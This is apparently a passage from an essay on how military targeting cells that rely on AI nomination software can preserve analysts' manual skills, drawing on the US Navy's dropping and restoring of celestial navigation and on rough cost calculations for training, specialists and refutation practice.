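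*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment with logic puzzles in which people used AI more when requests cost less. Those who asked for help did worse after it was removed, though they may have been weaker at puzzles to begin with. If a small cost discourages people from asking for the answer, a screen could put the machine's conclusion one click away instead of at the top. All these effects are from single sessions, and an analyst could learn to ignore a Friday message within a month.

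### Recruits, postings and languages

A unit could require recruits to build targets themselves before they use the software. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) lists several measures that institutions already use, including requiring workers to complete a minimum number of cases without AI before they get access to it. The oil company Shell, for example, requires new employees to frame a problem before they use AI.

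Suppose that five recruits join the cell each year, and each has to start by building ten targets. That takes a recruit ten weeks, or about 6 per cent of a three-year posting. If a veteran spends ten hours supervising each build, recruits and veterans together spend 2,500 hours a year on this training. The 10 per cent reserve provides 4,160 hours, which leaves 1,660, enough for each of the 15 veterans to build one target about every 19 weeks. A cell that can't reserve more time therefore has to choose between training its recruits well and keeping its veterans in practice, although supervising also gives veterans some practice.

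The choice should probably favour the recruits. The evidence that aids hinder learning, which comes from trials with students and programmers, is stronger than the evidence that experts' skills decay. Singh and colleagues reach a similar answer with an economic model of a single firm. In it, the firm does best when it keeps its least skilled workers most involved, because they have the most to learn and their involvement does most to build a useful fallback. But nobody has shown that ten builds are enough, or that staged access works in targeting.

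Recruits also need time to learn the district, and longer postings are the obvious way to provide it. If learning a district takes a year, an analyst on a two-year posting knows it for half of her stay, and one on a six-year posting for five-sixths. The main drawback is the harm to her career, at least under rules like those that discouraged US Air Force intelligence officers from staying in one area. Long familiarity can also make people complacent, as when Israeli officials explained away the warnings on the night before 7 October. And if software did all the reading, an analyst could spend six years in a post without learning what residents call the mill, so she also needs some hours for reading that no nomination has prompted.

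Language study is slower still. If five of the 20 analysts studied for four hours a week, it would take a total of 20 hours a week, and they might need years before they could follow slang on a poor phone line. Israel's order to teach its intelligence staff Arabic has produced no published results yet. For a small cell, recruiting one person who grew up speaking the language may be cheaper than teaching five, as long as the others consult that person before they approve a target.

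### The US Navy and the sextant

The US Navy dropped a manual skill, celestial navigation, and later decided to bring it back. Navigators use a sextant to measure the angles of the sun and stars, then work out the ship's position from them. Associated Press' *Naval Academy reinstates celestial navigation* reports that the academy, which trains naval officers, cut its required course in 1998 after a review found the subject outdated. By then, GPS could locate a ship to within feet, while a skilled navigator with a sextant might get within 1.5 miles. The Navy ended all its training in the subject in 2006.

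The Navy restored the training for ships' navigators in 2011, and the academy began teaching the subject again in 2015. Lieutenant Commander Ryan Rogers of the academy said the problem with relying on computers was that "there's no backup". He and others worried about cyber attacks. In *Charting a New Course*, the Navy's own account, Arneson (2015) considers other causes of failure more likely, such as electrical faults or broken satellites.

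The academy's revival of celestial navigation was small. Students got three hours of theory, with slides, homework and tests, which the Associated Press notes would not make them skilled with a sextant. Some got more practice elsewhere, such as on the offshore sailing team, which uses celestial navigation in a race to Bermuda once its boats are 50 miles from shore. A targeting unit could similarly announce that it had restored manual target development after giving its analysts only an afternoon of instruction and no practice.

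It is hard to say whether the Navy was wrong to drop celestial navigation. Rogers studied the stars for two weeks in 2004 before navigating a cruiser, and never needed the sextant. GPS had never been shut off. The Navy may have lost nothing by going without a backup for years, but it would still have been at risk if GPS had failed.

A sextant is useful for checking GPS as well as for replacing it in an outage. Captain Timothy Tisch, who taught celestial navigation at the US Merchant Marine Academy, said it was good practice to verify one navigational system with another. A ship's officer who takes a star sight might notice that the GPS position is ten miles out, even though the screen looks normal. An analyst who refutes a machine's nomination does the same kind of check.

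### A small group that keeps the whole skill

The Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching the subject, so Tisch could share his materials when the Naval Academy rebuilt its lessons. A military could deliberately do something similar by keeping a few analysts who build targets all the time.

In the cell of 20, the same 80 hours would cover two full-time specialists. Each would build a target a week, or about 50 a year instead of five, which should easily keep them in practice. The other 18 analysts would build none. In an outage, the cell could at first produce two targets a week, compared with up to 20 if everyone had stayed in practice. The specialists could teach the others, but teaching would cut into their own output.

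The specialists could also refute nominations. If each review took two hours, they could examine only 40 of the cell's 2,000 nominations a week, even if they built no targets. The cell would need a good rule for choosing those 40, and American doctrine on vetting suggests concentrating on places that might not be what they seem. But the checkers would have to recognise those places, and a checker who has never considered that the yard might belong to an irrigation merchant will not send it to the specialists.

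A group like this can also die out. Terry Carraway, a retired Navy captain, founded the Navigation Foundation in the early 1980s to keep celestial navigation alive, and at its peak it had more than 500 navigators. It disbanded in 2002 because, he said, "The old celestial navigators all passed away". The accounting firm had a single expert, who left soon after managers dropped the software. Two specialists are hardly safer than one unless new people keep joining them. If analysts filled the two posts in six-month turns, four would serve each year and the whole cell would have served in five years, assuming nobody left.

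Specialists also need someone senior to listen to them. Israel's "Other Opinion" unit formally existed for decades, but it shrank and lost its influence.

### Which skills a unit could let go

A cell that reserved 10 per cent of its time for building targets, ran quarterly exercises, asked analysts for a first judgement on one nomination in ten and taught five people a language would spend about 158 hours a week, or a fifth of its time. Some commanders would reasonably ask whether every skill is worth that much time.

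In Singh and colleagues' model, keeping workers involved lowers output today if the AI does the job better. For a single firm, it is therefore worthwhile only as insurance, which loses value as the AI becomes more reliable. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that people and AI together are often more capable than before, though the people alone may be less capable.

Suppose an outage happens one week in 100, and practice lets the cell build 20 targets that week instead of 10. Over the 100 weeks, analysts would practise for 8,000 hours to gain ten extra targets, or 800 hours per target. On those numbers, practice is a very inefficient way to prepare for outages. It looks better if we count the 200 targets that analysts built while practising, but the software might have found many of those anyway.

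The calculation is different for refutation because, in the model, an AI failure means that the AI can't be used and the worker takes over. That describes an outage much better than a silent failure. Suppose that 1 per cent of the 2,000 weekly nominations are false. If practice raises the share that analysts reject from 40 to 70 per cent, they stop six more false targets a week, or 600 over the same 100 weeks. Practice would have this benefit even if the software never broke down, but the benefit would shrink if the software made fewer mistakes.

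With the Navy's questions in mind, a unit might sort its skills like this. The times are guesses.

| Skill | Need for it while the software works | Time to regain it | Sensible choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying coordinates and formatting folders | None | Days | Let it lapse |
| Searching large areas of imagery by eye | Occasional | Weeks or months | Keep it in a few people |
| Building a target from raw reporting | Finding what the software misses | Months | Teach it to recruits and keep specialists |
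| Thinking of innocent explanations and testing them | Every nomination | Unknown | Have everyone practise it |
| Language and area knowledge | Every ambiguous nomination | Years | Protect it with long postings and recruitment |

The third row is the doubtful one. If analysts can learn to refute targets by practising refutation, most of them could stop building targets and the unit would lose little. If they learn it mainly by building, as our analyst did when she tried to prove her own candidate wrong, a unit that lets building lapse will eventually get worse at refuting too. A military could find out by giving one group of recruits 400 hours of practice at building targets and a second group 400 hours at refuting them, then testing both groups on the same false nominations.
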